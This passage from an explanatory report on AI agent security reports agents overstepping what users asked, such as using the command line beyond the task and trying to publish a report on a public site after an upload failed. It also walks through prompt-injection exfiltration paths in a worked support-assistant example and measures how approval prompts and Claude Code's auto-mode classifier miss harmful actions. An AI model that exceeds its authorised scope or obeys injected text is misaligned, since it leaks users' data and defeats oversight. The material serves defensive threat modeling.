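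PromptArmor sells connector monitoring, so it has a commercial reason to make these changes sound alarming. Its figure of one change every nine minutes covers all the connectors together, or about one change per connector every 16 days, and most connectors did not change. Many changes were probably harmless, such as a clearer description. The study covers what the directories offered, which may be more than a given company had enabled.

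Some of the figures may understate the problem, however. The two directories listed only 1,442 connectors at the start, so the 2,517 presumably include many that were added during the study and had less time to change. Popular services such as Slack, GitHub and Dropbox were also among the connectors with the most changes. Even at the average rate, a company with five randomly chosen connectors would have had about a 90% chance that at least one changed within the six weeks.

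OpenAI had probably reviewed many of the changes on its side. Under its rules around that time, a published app's tools were "locked for safety" (quoted by a developer in *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission*), and the maker had to resubmit the app to change them. A reply in jbrodriguez's forum thread *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin* calls the published version a "reviewed snapshot". OpenAI has since relaxed this rule. It now scans each published connector daily, and changes go live once they pass automated checks, according to its *Upload and submit your plugin*.

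These checks can stop a tool with a deceptive description, but they can't take account of what else a particular customer's agents can do.

### What happens to a newly added tool

Whether a company notices a change depends partly on its own procedures and partly on how it has configured the product. Some smaller products turn on every tool by default. Future AGI's *Choose connector tools* explains that each successful scan of a connector enables all the tools it finds, and that customers should switch off the ones they don't want.

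| Procedure or setting | When an approved connector gains a tool |
|---|---|
| Dartmouth's review | The rule requires a new review, if someone notices the change |
| Harvard's approved list | The connector stays on the list, and users should check its permissions |
| ChatGPT: enable all new actions | Agents can use the tool once OpenAI's checks pass |
| ChatGPT: only enable new read actions | A read tool starts working, but a write tool stays off |
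| ChatGPT: disable new actions | The tool stays off until an administrator enables it |
| Anthropic's developer platform, by default | The agent needs approval to use the tool |
| Future AGI's console | The next scan enables the tool |

OpenAI's guide doesn't specify which of the three ChatGPT settings is the default, and some apps don't offer them. For those apps, an administrator can decide who may use the app but can't turn off individual tools. New apps are generally off for Enterprise and Edu customers until an administrator enables them, while apps are on by default for Business customers.

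Allowing only new read actions is a compromise that would still miss some dangerous changes. A new read tool can bring in strangers' text or reach another store of private data. It can also be a way for private data to leave, as search queries were in ChatGPT's deep research. Disabling all new actions is safer but takes more work. A company that used Slack's connector would have had 18 new tools to consider in six weeks.

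A stricter system can fail in another way. When a company adds its own app to ChatGPT, the agent uses a frozen copy of the app's tools until an administrator publishes an update. This prevents new tools from being added automatically, but *MCP App updates / notification* notes that ChatGPT doesn't alert administrators when an app needs review. Users may find that something has stopped working.

Anthropic chose its developer platform's default so that new tools on an MCP server would not run without approval. Developers can switch a trusted server to automatic approval, which would presumably cover its future tools too. The default also relies on people reading the approval prompts, but many click through them out of habit.

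All of these controls respond to a change in one connector. When an employee starts using Confluence and Zendesk together, neither connector has changed, so none of the controls respond.

### Settings that pass the decision on

Vendors have a good reason to leave some decisions to their customers. A hospital and a design studio keep different data, and an AI company can't know which of their files are sensitive. But a customer deciding whether to turn on a setting may not know what the vendor knows about how data could leak, such as whether the product's chat window loads outside images.

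Administrators can also create combinations without choosing them. In Claude's Enterprise plan, an employee gets the permissions from all of their custom roles. In Anthropic's example, one role gives everyone web search and memory, and another gives engineers Cowork and Claude Code. An engineer gets all four, although whoever wrote the engineering role may have thought only about programming. An administrator can't use one role to remove what another grants. A role set to "All capabilities" also includes new features as soon as Anthropic launches them, so an administrator who chooses it approves features that don't exist yet.

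OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists six kinds of control over an app in a managed workspace, including who may use the app and when ChatGPT must ask first. A limit on what the agent does directly in a service doesn't necessarily apply to a synced copy of the same data, so the agent could still retrieve Google Drive documents from the copy after an administrator restricts live access. ChatGPT's Workspace Agents, which employees can build for others to use, have separate controls. The builder decides which actions the agent may take and when it must ask the person using it.

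The user often makes the last choice. Anthropic lets Claude users turn connectors on and off for each conversation. An employee can therefore avoid a dangerous combination, but only by thinking about it while working on something else.

There is some evidence that people set an agent's permissions by habit. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, reports that the agents' autonomy varied much more between developers than between activities. If developers had based permissions mainly on risk, the activity should have mattered more, since deleting a database is riskier than writing a test whoever does it. The study also found that only 20% of developers logged or audited their agents' actions, so most would have few records for checking their choices later. It recommends that teams agree on permissions.

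### Pressure to approve quickly

Reviewing a combination takes time and may make the product less useful. Of the IBM developers Lee and colleagues interviewed, 22 said that reducing risks added engineering costs, ten said it competed with business priorities, and nine mentioned time pressure. One said the team had "prioritized other functionalities first". *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) similarly reports that the interviewed teams put quality and correctness ahead of security.

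App makers want faster approval too. In *OpenAI needs a faster review funnel already approved apps*, developers complained of waiting weeks or months for OpenAI to approve small changes to published apps. An OpenAI employee apologised and later said that publication had become much faster. OpenAI has also removed some repeated checks. According to *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup*, once OpenAI has approved an app to embed external web pages, new versions no longer get another sensitive-feature review just because they embed those pages.

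The complaints may have encouraged OpenAI to replace resubmission with daily scans, but they were reasonable. One developer had waited almost two months to release a fix for a small bug. Slow reviews can also harm security by delaying fixes for vulnerabilities.

Customers feel the same pressure. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports a survey of 3,600 business decision-makers at large companies, 87% of whom said that AI projects need faster authorisation for the company to stay competitive. Within that group, 91% also wanted more effective approval, monitoring and control. These wishes are compatible, since a review can be both slow and poor. But a company that only speeds up its reviews will probably give reviewers less time to ask what else an agent can do.

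The security company Illumio surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 70% of their organisations let AI make decisions that had needed human approval a year earlier, while only 49% could see and audit everything an agent did. Illumio benefits when companies worry about this, and both surveys rely on what managers believe about their own companies. The surveys also cover oversight in general, so they don't show how many companies review combinations.

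Permissions are easier to add than to remove. According to Anthropic's course for administrators, widening access "costs members nothing", while revoking it breaks the workflows they have built. Administrators who remove a connector will hear from everyone who used it, but they may never hear about access that is too broad.

But commercial pressure sometimes favours caution. One IBM developer prioritised the risk of exposing personal data to outside tools because clients always worried about it. Of the 35, 11 considered the legal or financial consequences of breaking regulations. In the survey of 3,600 decision-makers, 45% ranked strong governance, access controls and responsible use among their highest priorities, compared with 26% for deploying AI as fast as possible. Buyers who ask about combinations could give vendors a reason to check them.

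### Does anyone review the combination?

Some teams do check how tools combine. One of the IBM developers described an agent that could use both Google Search and a sales database. The team had noticed that these tools, each acceptable alone, could leak data together. If the database held confidential data that the company had not approved for Google, the agent would "never call those two combinations".

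Other companies, including Microsoft with Copilot and Google with Antigravity, knew of the danger and still offered the product. They either trusted their defences too much or accepted the risk.

Some teams, then, do review the combination. Such reviews seem most likely when one team controls all the parts, as the IBM team did, and least likely when a customer assembles an agent from several companies' connectors. The evidence isn't good enough to estimate how common they are. Lee and colleagues recruited people at a single company who had already dealt with agents' risks, so their participants were probably more careful than most.

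Teams can also limit a combination without examining it. *Measuring Agents in Production* found that some teams rely on an agent's design for security, for instance by making it read-only. This prevents a lot of damage, but not every leak.

A rule against a combination also needs something to enforce it. Many of the IBM developers' agents had rules written into their prompts, and one developer said "the constraints are not really constraints" because an agent can break them. The ban on using the sales database with Google Search would be much more reliable if software blocked the second tool after the agent had used the first.

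For the agent with Confluence and Zendesk, the administrator is in the best position to notice the problem. Anthropic lets administrators view an employee's "effective role", which lists every feature and connector the employee can use and which role grants each one. An administrator could see both connectors there, but would still have to know that Zendesk contains text written by customers.

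## How can a team threat-model a feature before release?

A threat model is a structured account of what could go wrong in a system, who could cause it and what would stop it. For example, an administrator who sees both Confluence and Zendesk in an employee's list of connectors could use a threat model to work out whether a customer's ticket might expose an internal article.

A simpler agent that does similar work might be a company's support assistant, which reads customers' tickets, looks up customer records and drafts replies for staff to check and send. Customers often include links, such as to screenshots, forum posts about the same fault or delivery tracking pages. Staff open these links by hand, so the product team proposes that the assistant open them instead.

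### Drawing the system

Security engineers usually begin with a data-flow diagram. It shows the programs that process data, the places that store it, and the people and outside systems that exchange it with the product. Arrows mark each flow between them. The engineers then draw trust boundaries, lines that separate parts controlled by different people. Data that crosses a boundary should be checked, because the sender and receiver may have different goals.

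Before the new feature, four data flows matter: tickets from customers to the assistant, records from the company's database to the assistant, drafts from the assistant to staff, and replies from staff to customers. The first and last cross the boundary between the company and the outside world. The feature adds two more flows across that boundary, the assistant's request to a website and the page that comes back.

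The engineers then go through the diagram with a checklist. One of the best known is Microsoft's STRIDE, named after six kinds of threat:

| Threat | Meaning | A question about the link feature |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | Could a website pose as the company's own status page? |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Could someone change the page after the customer pastes the link? |
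| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | Do the logs show which address the assistant opened, and for which ticket? |
| Information disclosure | Revealing data to the wrong person | Could the request contain customer data? |
| Denial of service | Making a system unusable | Could an enormous page keep the assistant busy for hours? |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one should not have | Could a customer make the assistant open the company's internal pages? |

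A team can find real problems by asking these questions. The last one matters because a program on the company's network can often open pages that outsiders can't, so the team should block internal addresses whatever else it decides.

### What the checklist misses

In ordinary software, an engineer could answer the question about information disclosure by reading the code. If the code that opens pages copies the address from the ticket and never reads the customer database, the request can't contain anything from the database.

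In the assistant, by contrast, the model writes the address itself after reading the ticket and perhaps a customer's record. Text on any incoming arrow may therefore affect what leaves on any outgoing one. The diagram has the right arrows, but it doesn't show that a stranger's text could determine how they connect.

*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) uses the term "semantic attack surface" for all the text that can steer a model in this way. This includes tool descriptions, which a data-flow diagram would normally leave out because in ordinary software they are only documentation. The paper argues that older frameworks have no suitable category for such attacks. ATT&CK, a catalogue of how attackers behave in ordinary computer systems, covers actions such as opening files and making network connections. An engineer would have to record a misleading tool description there as a supply-chain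 compromise, although the attack works quite differently.

Their own list has 38 threats to systems that use MCP. They included only threats that someone had already carried out, in a laboratory or in a real product. One group includes attacks that chain harmless tools together to leak data. They were able to assign STRIDE categories to their threats, so a team can still use STRIDE to name the harm once it has found the attack path, but STRIDE gives little help with finding that path.

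Microsoft wrote a new list for a similar reason. Its *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) explains that the company's red team, which attacks Microsoft's own products to test them, was facing threats that did not fit existing frameworks.

Two changes to ordinary threat modeling would help a lot. The team can assume, as David C recommends, that anyone whose text reaches the model might control every tool the agent has. It can also trace whole routes through the agent, from a source of text to a point where data can leave, rather than checking each arrow in a data-flow diagram separately. Looking for bugs in each part is not enough because, as Microsoft notes, an agent can be "working as designed" while doing things that a person would probably not approve.

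### What the agent frameworks add

OWASP published a list of ten risks for agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the launch post (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), names a past incident for six of them. Two of the ten risks clearly apply to the support assistant: "goal hijack", in which hostile text changes what the agent is trying to do, and "tool misuse". A third, "human-agent trust exploitation", is easier to overlook. It occurs when a polished explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful. The staff who check drafts are part of the system too, and a stranger's text can make a bad draft look convincing to them.

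The list works better when a team considers its ten questions together. Sotiropoulos and colleagues put EchoLeak under goal hijack and the GitHub MCP leak under supply-chain vulnerabilities, yet in both cases a stranger's text made an agent release private data. If a company gave each heading to a different specialist, they might all miss how the parts of such a leak fit together.

OWASP also introduced the principle of "least agency", which Aikido, a security company, summarises as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. It goes further than least privilege, which limits what an agent can reach, by also limiting what the agent may decide. For the link feature, a team might ask whether the model needs to choose which links to open.

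MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems. Its entry *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* describes attackers who send data out by putting it in the inputs of an agent's own tools. The examples include emails, edited documents and updates to customer records. If a support team's assistant could update a customer record, and customers could see part of that record on their account pages, an attacker could use the update to extract data.

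A team could use entries like this to list the ways data can leave its product. But MITRE's definition covers tools that can write, and a tool for opening web pages appears only to read, so a team that relied on the definition alone could easily miss the link feature.

*MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes MITRE's analysis of incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that can finish tasks without continuous human oversight. The analysts looked for "chokepoint techniques", steps that attackers depend on. A chokepoint is a good place for a control because blocking one step can stop several attacks. In the support assistant, the tool that opens pages is a chokepoint because every new leak through a web request has to pass through it.

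The US standards agency NIST has made less progress on practical instructions. In January 2026 it asked the public for information about agent security. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents bring new threats, and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. According to the Technology Policy Institute (2026), the most common requests in the responses included a version of NIST's guidance adapted for agents and a "deterministic" layer of enforcement, meaning software rules that give the same answer every time.

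NIST plans to provide the guidance through overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" for AI) lists single agents and groups of agents among its proposed topics, but in late October the only outline available was for predictive AI. Agents come last in the release order that NIST (2026) proposed in January, and the series won't be final until 2027.

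On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft that focuses on attacks on agents and adds an index of them. Comments are due by 18 December. The draft will help teams use the same words for the same attacks, but a team that wants to release a feature this month still needs a procedure.

### OpenAI's enterprise guide

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), published in August, comes closer to one. It suggests assessing an agent by three things:

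- Reachable surface. This covers the data and systems open to the agent, what it can do with them and where it can send things.
- Effective blast radius. This is the harm that remains possible after the product enforces its controls.
- Maximum completed effect. This is the most serious thing the agent can finish before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

OpenAI's example is an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts responses, much like the support assistant. Its reachable surface is broad because it can read sensitive records and prepare messages to outsiders. Requiring approval before it sends a message limits that action, but doesn't stop data from leaving by another permitted route.

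The maximum completed effect is probably the most useful of these ideas for assessing the link feature. Without the feature, the worst thing the assistant can complete alone is showing a bad draft to an employee. With it, the assistant could send part of a customer's record to a stranger's website before any draft appears.

In its guide, OpenAI recommends starting with separate components, such as credentials and individual tools, because they are easier to model than a whole system. It also tells teams to review each capability in combination with the others, which avoids the weakness of reviewing one connector at a time, and to treat tests of combinations as "first-class security tests". It gives the examples of access to sensitive data combined with external sending, which creates a path for disclosure, and a command line combined with unrestricted network access, which can get around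 higher-level controls.

The guide calls for an "expansion gate" before a team expands what an agent can do. The team writes down how the agent could fail or be abused, what can influence its decisions and which actions need approval. It also confirms that someone has approved the extra authority, and that monitoring and recovery plans still cover the agent. This makes it harder for the team to add a way for data to leave the system merely because users asked for the feature.

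The team reviews the agent again whenever it gains tools, data access or autonomy, or moves to a different execution environment. If a supplier's update adds an action to a connector, the action stays off until its owner has reviewed it. In PromptArmor's six-week study, some read-only connectors gained write tools. This rule would have kept those tools off until they were reviewed, if the company had noticed the update.

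OpenAI separates controls that enforce a limit from checks that only advise. A second model can review a proposed action and recommend that a person examine it, but OpenAI warns against relying on this alone to prevent an action that must never happen automatically. It also recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. For the link feature, that means checking the address in the software that makes the request rather than telling the model to be careful.

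The guide doesn't say how large a blast radius is acceptable, which leaves the hardest judgement to the reader. It also gives no results from companies that have followed it. OpenAI sells agents and benefits when customers feel ready to give them more work, though most of the guide's advice would slow customers in doing so.

### Labelling the tools

The support team's first step is to label each tool with the parts of the lethal trifecta it supplies. Suppose the assistant handles one ticket at a time, it can search every customer's record as staff can, and its drafts appear as plain text, so they can't load outside images.

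| Tool | Untrusted input? | Private data? | Way out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a ticket | Yes, from the customer | Only that customer's message | No |
| Look up customer records | Possibly, in fields that customers fill in | Yes | No |
| Draft a reply | No | No | Only if staff send it |
| Open a link (proposed) | Yes, from anyone who can write on the page | No, if software blocks internal addresses | Yes, at once |

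The proposed feature supplies two of the three parts. It brings in text from whoever wrote the page, and it sends a request that the website's owner can read. The assistant already has the third, the customer records.

Only staff use the assistant, but anyone can file a ticket. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, notes that agents dealing with public channels are more exposed to untrusted input.

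Teams should test these labels, because a tool's description can differ from what the tool does. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) tried to separate eight harmless tools from eight with innocent descriptions but malicious code. Using only the descriptions, its main set of rules rejected five malicious tools and five harmless ones, no better than chance. With records of what the tools did in trial runs as well, it rejected six malicious tools and no harmless ones, though it restricted all eight harmless tools.

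The support team's page opener might do more than its description suggests, even though it isn't malicious. It might load every image on a page or send the employee's login details with a request. The team could see what it sends by running it against a website they control.

### Tracing the paths

For simplicity, treat the customer records as one private source and ignore the text that customers can enter in them. The assistant then starts with one untrusted source, one private source and one way out, which makes a single path. The feature raises the number of untrusted sources to two and the number of ways out to two, so there are now four:

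| Path | New? | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket → customer record → reply | No | Staff read the draft |
| Web page → customer record → reply | Yes | Staff read the draft |
| Ticket → customer record → web request | Yes | Nothing |
| Web page → customer record → web request | Yes | Nothing |

A malicious customer can write a ticket that makes the assistant look up someone else's details and include them in a web address it opens. The web request then leaks the details, even if the assistant never reads a hostile page.

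When the hostile text is on the web page, the customer who linked to it may be innocent. The page might be a public forum where other people discuss the same fault, and a stranger might have left instructions in a comment, so checking who sent the ticket would not help.

In terms of Meta's Rule of Two, the assistant already read untrusted text and private data, but staff supervised its communication with the outside world. The feature removes that supervision.

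Limiting the assistant to the record of the customer who wrote the ticket would help whatever the team decides about links. A hostile customer would then mostly get their own data back, though records often contain internal notes that the company wouldn't want them to read. A stranger on a forum could still obtain the innocent customer's details. Staff would also no longer be able to use the assistant to check whether other customers had reported the same fault.

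### Four possible decisions

The costs and risks of each decision follow from how the design works, and a team would need its own tests to confirm them.

| Decision | Help lost | Risk left |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the feature | Staff keep opening links by hand | The old path through replies, and staff may visit harmful sites themselves |
| Open only the exact link supplied | The assistant can't follow a page's links or search the site | The page can influence a draft, and the choice of links can reveal data |
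| Open links in a separate session without customer records, which returns fixed fields | Anything on the page that fits no field | The page can supply false values, and the old path through replies remains |
| Ask staff each time | Staff have to stop and check every address | Staff may approve a bad address, and the page can then influence a draft |

Under the exact-link rule, software compares each address with the links in the ticket and blocks any that doesn't match, so the model can't add a customer's details to an address. But if the model still chooses which links to open, its choice can reveal information, as it did on Ayush Paul's website. A customer could paste 30 links to a site they control. The assistant could then reveal up to 30 bits by opening some links and not others, which is enough for a nine-digit account number.

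The team can close this gap by having software, rather than the model, choose which links to open. The software could open the first link, or the first three, as soon as the ticket arrives and before the model has read any customer record, so the requests would be the same whatever the records contained. The page's text would still be in the same session as the records, so it could still affect the reply. Opening links automatically could also trigger unwanted actions, such as confirming an appointment or cancelling a subscription.

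A separate session of the model, with no access to customer records, also handles the page's text. It opens the page and fills in a short form with fields such as the type of page, the product version and the error code. Software discards any value that isn't on a field's fixed list. If the form allows 1,000 combinations of answers, a hostile page can pass at most about ten bits to the main session, and it cannot pass an instruction. The page can still supply false information, such as a wrong error code, which might lead to bad advice that staff may not notice.

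Two small conveniences would undermine this design. One is letting the main assistant write a question for the second session, such as "Does this page explain the customer's billing problem?" The question could contain private data, which the second session could leak through its web requests. Software should therefore pass on only the link, and the main assistant should not choose which link. The other is adding a free-text field to the form, which would let the page's author write to the main session again.

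Asking staff to approve each address may achieve little here. To judge an address properly, an employee has to read all of it and compare it with the ticket, and by then they could have opened the link themselves. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) rates both human approval and isolation high for security. Goel rates human approval low for autonomy, with long delays and a danger that people tire of approving things, and isolation medium for autonomy, with shorter delays. These ratings are judgements that depend on the setting, but they fit the support assistant fairly well.

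The best choice depends on what staff need from the links. The team could review a hundred old tickets that contain links and note what staff used from each page. If staff mostly wanted error codes and delivery statuses, the separate session would keep most of the benefit and remove most of the new risk. If they mostly needed long explanations, opening the exact link automatically would be more useful, but then the records would be protected from whoever wrote the page only if staff caught the problem when reading each draft. If few tickets contain links that matter, the team would lose almost nothing by refusing the feature.

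### Testing the paths

OpenAI recommends hiding harmful instructions in otherwise useful material, then tracing the path to the affected system to confirm that something limited the result. The support team could add an invented customer with a distinctive reference number to a test database, then put hostile text in test tickets and on test pages and look for the number in every draft and outgoing request. Since a model could disguise the number, the team should also check that every request exactly matches a link in the ticket.

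The team learns little about the controls when the model refuses to follow the hostile text. An attack that works 2% of the time has about a two-in-three chance of failing 20 times in a row. So the team should also test each control without the model, for example by having a small program request an address that isn't in the ticket. The software should block the request every time.

Even a short test can expose a serious problem. Goel gave an agent based on GPT-5.1 five tools and ran it without protections ten times in each of four scenarios. In the scenario on combining tools, secrets leaked through a script in all ten runs. In another, the task required only reading and writing files, but the agent used the command line in four of ten runs. Goel designed the scenarios to bring out these risks, so the rates don't predict how often such problems occur in real products.

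There is also some evidence that rules about combinations of actions catch problems that other rules miss. Besides vetting tools, Ravindran and Deochake tested whether software could decide which actions to permit while an agent works. Of their 20 scenarios, 12 involved a single action and eight involved several. With a full set of rules, the software judged all 20 correctly. Without the rules about combinations, it still judged all 12 single actions correctly but wrongly allowed four of the eight combinations. In one example, a tool for querying a database and a tool for updating a GitHub project were each acceptable, but using them in sequence would have sent database records to an outside service.

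The results were similar when a language model made the decisions. With explicit rules, including a table of risky combinations, it judged every scenario correctly. Without them, it wrongly blocked four permitted actions and allowed one that it should have blocked. A team that asks a model to help with its review should probably give it the labels and paths, not just a list of tools.

These results are encouraging, but the test was small, and Ravindran and Deochake wrote both the scenarios and the rules. They also tested software that checks actions as they happen, rather than people reviewing a feature before release, so their study doesn't measure whether threat-modeling features helps a team find more flaws.

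### The review record

A review is more likely to remain useful if its results fit on one page that the product team can update. The record needs one owner for the whole combination, since separate owners for the ticket system, the customer database and the page opener could each approve their own part. For the separate-session design, it might look like this, with invented test results:

| Entry | Support assistant: opening customers' links |
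|---|---|
| Owner | Product manager for the support assistant |
| Decision | Open links in a separate session that returns fixed fields |
| Untrusted input | Tickets, web pages, record fields that customers fill in |
| Private data | Customer records |
| Ways out | Replies, web requests |
| Ticket → record → reply | The assistant sees only the ticket author's record, and staff read every draft |
| Page → record → reply | Only values from fixed lists reach the main session, and staff read every draft |
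| Ticket → record → web request | The main session has no web access, and software opens the links before it starts |
| Page → record → web request | The session that opens pages cannot read records |
| Maximum completed effect | A request to an address that the customer supplied |
| Test results | Software refused all 200 requests for other addresses. The invented customer's number appeared in no request. Five of 50 test pages put a false error code in a draft, and staff caught three |
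| Accepted risks | Wrong advice based on a false error code, and links that do something when opened |
| Review again if | The assistant gains a tool or data source, a field or its list of values changes, drafts begin to display images or link previews, replies go out without a staff check, or a supplier changes a connector |

The team should record the test results even when they are unflattering. Here, staff missed two of the five false error codes, so the team shouldn't count on them to catch every bad draft. It also helps to record the maximum completed effect separately, so that anyone considering a later feature can quickly check whether that maximum would still hold.

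The team should also set a date for another review, in case nobody notices one of the listed changes. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's logic to AI and supports continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems.

The fixed fields will probably change first, because staff will find that the form leaves out something useful and ask for a short summary of each page. That summary would let anyone who can write on a linked page send text to the session that holds the customer's record. The change will look minor to the product team because it adds no new tool, connector or permission.

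## Can human approval or a more resistant model make a wide scope safe?

The support team could skip most of this redesign if staff, an automated check or the model itself reliably stopped bad requests. The assistant could then open links in the same session as the customer records without leaking a customer's details to a stranger.

Many coding agents already rely on such checks. By default, Claude Code used to ask the developer before running commands or editing files. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, which replaces most of these approval prompts with an automated check, the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

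Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues for keeping a wide scope and relying on an automated check. Developers who face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day stop reading them or turn them off. Software applies the same test to the hundredth action as to the first, and the agent can work for hours without interruption. On this view, the check should be compared with how people actually answer prompts, which is much worse than careful review. Among business customers, auto mode users also submit about 25% more code changes, though this may be because the keenest users adopted it first.

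### How people answer approval prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too, so the high rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before it starts work, so they do object when there is something worth reading. But a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, which avoids the prompts altogether.

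Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to directly measure attention to approval prompts. The testers did coding work in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

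Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining numbers follow from that:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of them. Requiring both auto mode and the testers to approve each command would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

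Testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but some of the drop may be because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner and so make up more of the later group.

The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and a developer working on a live database might check more carefully. But people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated. Anthropic also benefits commercially if customers let agents run longer, but the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for any of these factors to explain.

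People can do better under easier conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven. They read plain descriptions instead of commands, had no other work to do, and finished before they could get very tired.

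Even so, they let through about 40%. Asking less often didn't help. In another group, a model approved the actions it classified as routine and referred the rest to the participant. It referred all seven of the excessive actions, and participants approved 46% of them. A third group wrote standing rules before the day began, but chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. They approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about.

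Reviewing code carefully doesn't seem to make developers much more careful about approving actions either. In the survey of 203 developers behind *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most of an agent's code often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. The requests developers most often approved this way were for access to the internet, outside services or connected tools, which are the most likely to open an outbound channel.

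Even an attentive user can't always tell from an approval prompt what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

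*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as a limited resource that each approval prompt depletes. In its model, which did not involve human subjects, requiring approval for more actions can make a system less safe. Anthropic's figures show how this could happen. Suppose a person catches 5% of dangerous actions when shown every action, but 17% of the dangerous actions they see when shown only a few. A filter that picks out those few would then improve safety if it passed on at least 30% of all dangerous actions, since 17% of 30% is about 5%.

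Meta's Rule of Two accepts a person's approval as supervision, but a person who approves almost everything is hardly supervising.

### What the automated check misses

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes auto mode's two parts. A probe scans what the agent's tools return and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to take over the agent. Then a classifier, itself a language model, judges each potentially harmful action before it runs.

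The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' output or the agent's explanations. Text on a hostile web page therefore can't influence the classifier directly, and neither can a misled agent's justifications. If a web page prompts the agent to send passwords to an outside site, the classifier only has to detect that the user didn't ask for this.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter flags anything doubtful, and a slower reasoning stage then rechecks those actions. Used alone, the filter blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's own staff. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4%, but in a set of 52 real cases where Claude had gone further than its user wanted, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

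Anthropic chose the more permissive version, presumably because few developers would put up with a tool that blocked one in twelve harmless actions. So the strictness of an automated check is also a product decision that affects security.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" is probably not asking the agent to overwrite the project's history. More capable models may judge this better, but sometimes a request doesn't make clear what the user wanted.

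Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used the results to strengthen the classifier. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, including on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because these attacks were designed to find weaknesses.

In real use, 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users had also chosen their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In one case inside Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, and auto mode stopped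 it. No attacker was involved, and a tired user could easily have approved the request.

In late October, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in most Claude apps on the same plans. But its August figures cover only Claude Code, and an assistant that reads email and shared documents will face different attacks from one that writes software.

### What no successful attacks can show

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test resistance to prompt injection. The company wrote 72 scenarios, kept them from Anthropic, and ran each ten times. Successful attacks would have caused serious harm such as data theft or financial fraud. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. In OpenAI's Codex, which used a similar automated review, 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol.

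A result of zero doesn't mean the true rate is zero. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance stays above 5% when *p* is below roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians therefore use 3/*n* as an upper bound, with 95% confidence, when they have seen no successes. For 720 independent attempts, the bound would be about 0.4%.

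But the ten runs of each scenario are not independent, because they use the same hostile text in the same setting. An attack that fails once will probably fail again. At the extreme, the repeats add no information, which leaves 72 independent results and an upper bound of 3/72, or about 4%. The right upper bound is between 0.4% and 4%, but the published results don't show where. Similarly, the roughly 42 successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol could have come from as few as five scenarios.

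Both bounds apply only to attacks like those in the test. Those attacks were tuned against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, but a serious attacker would tune theirs against the current model with the check switched on. NIST says tests of agent hijacking need to adapt because a system that resists known attacks may still fall to new ones. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) also covers an adaptive method, drawing on a study of 14 models.

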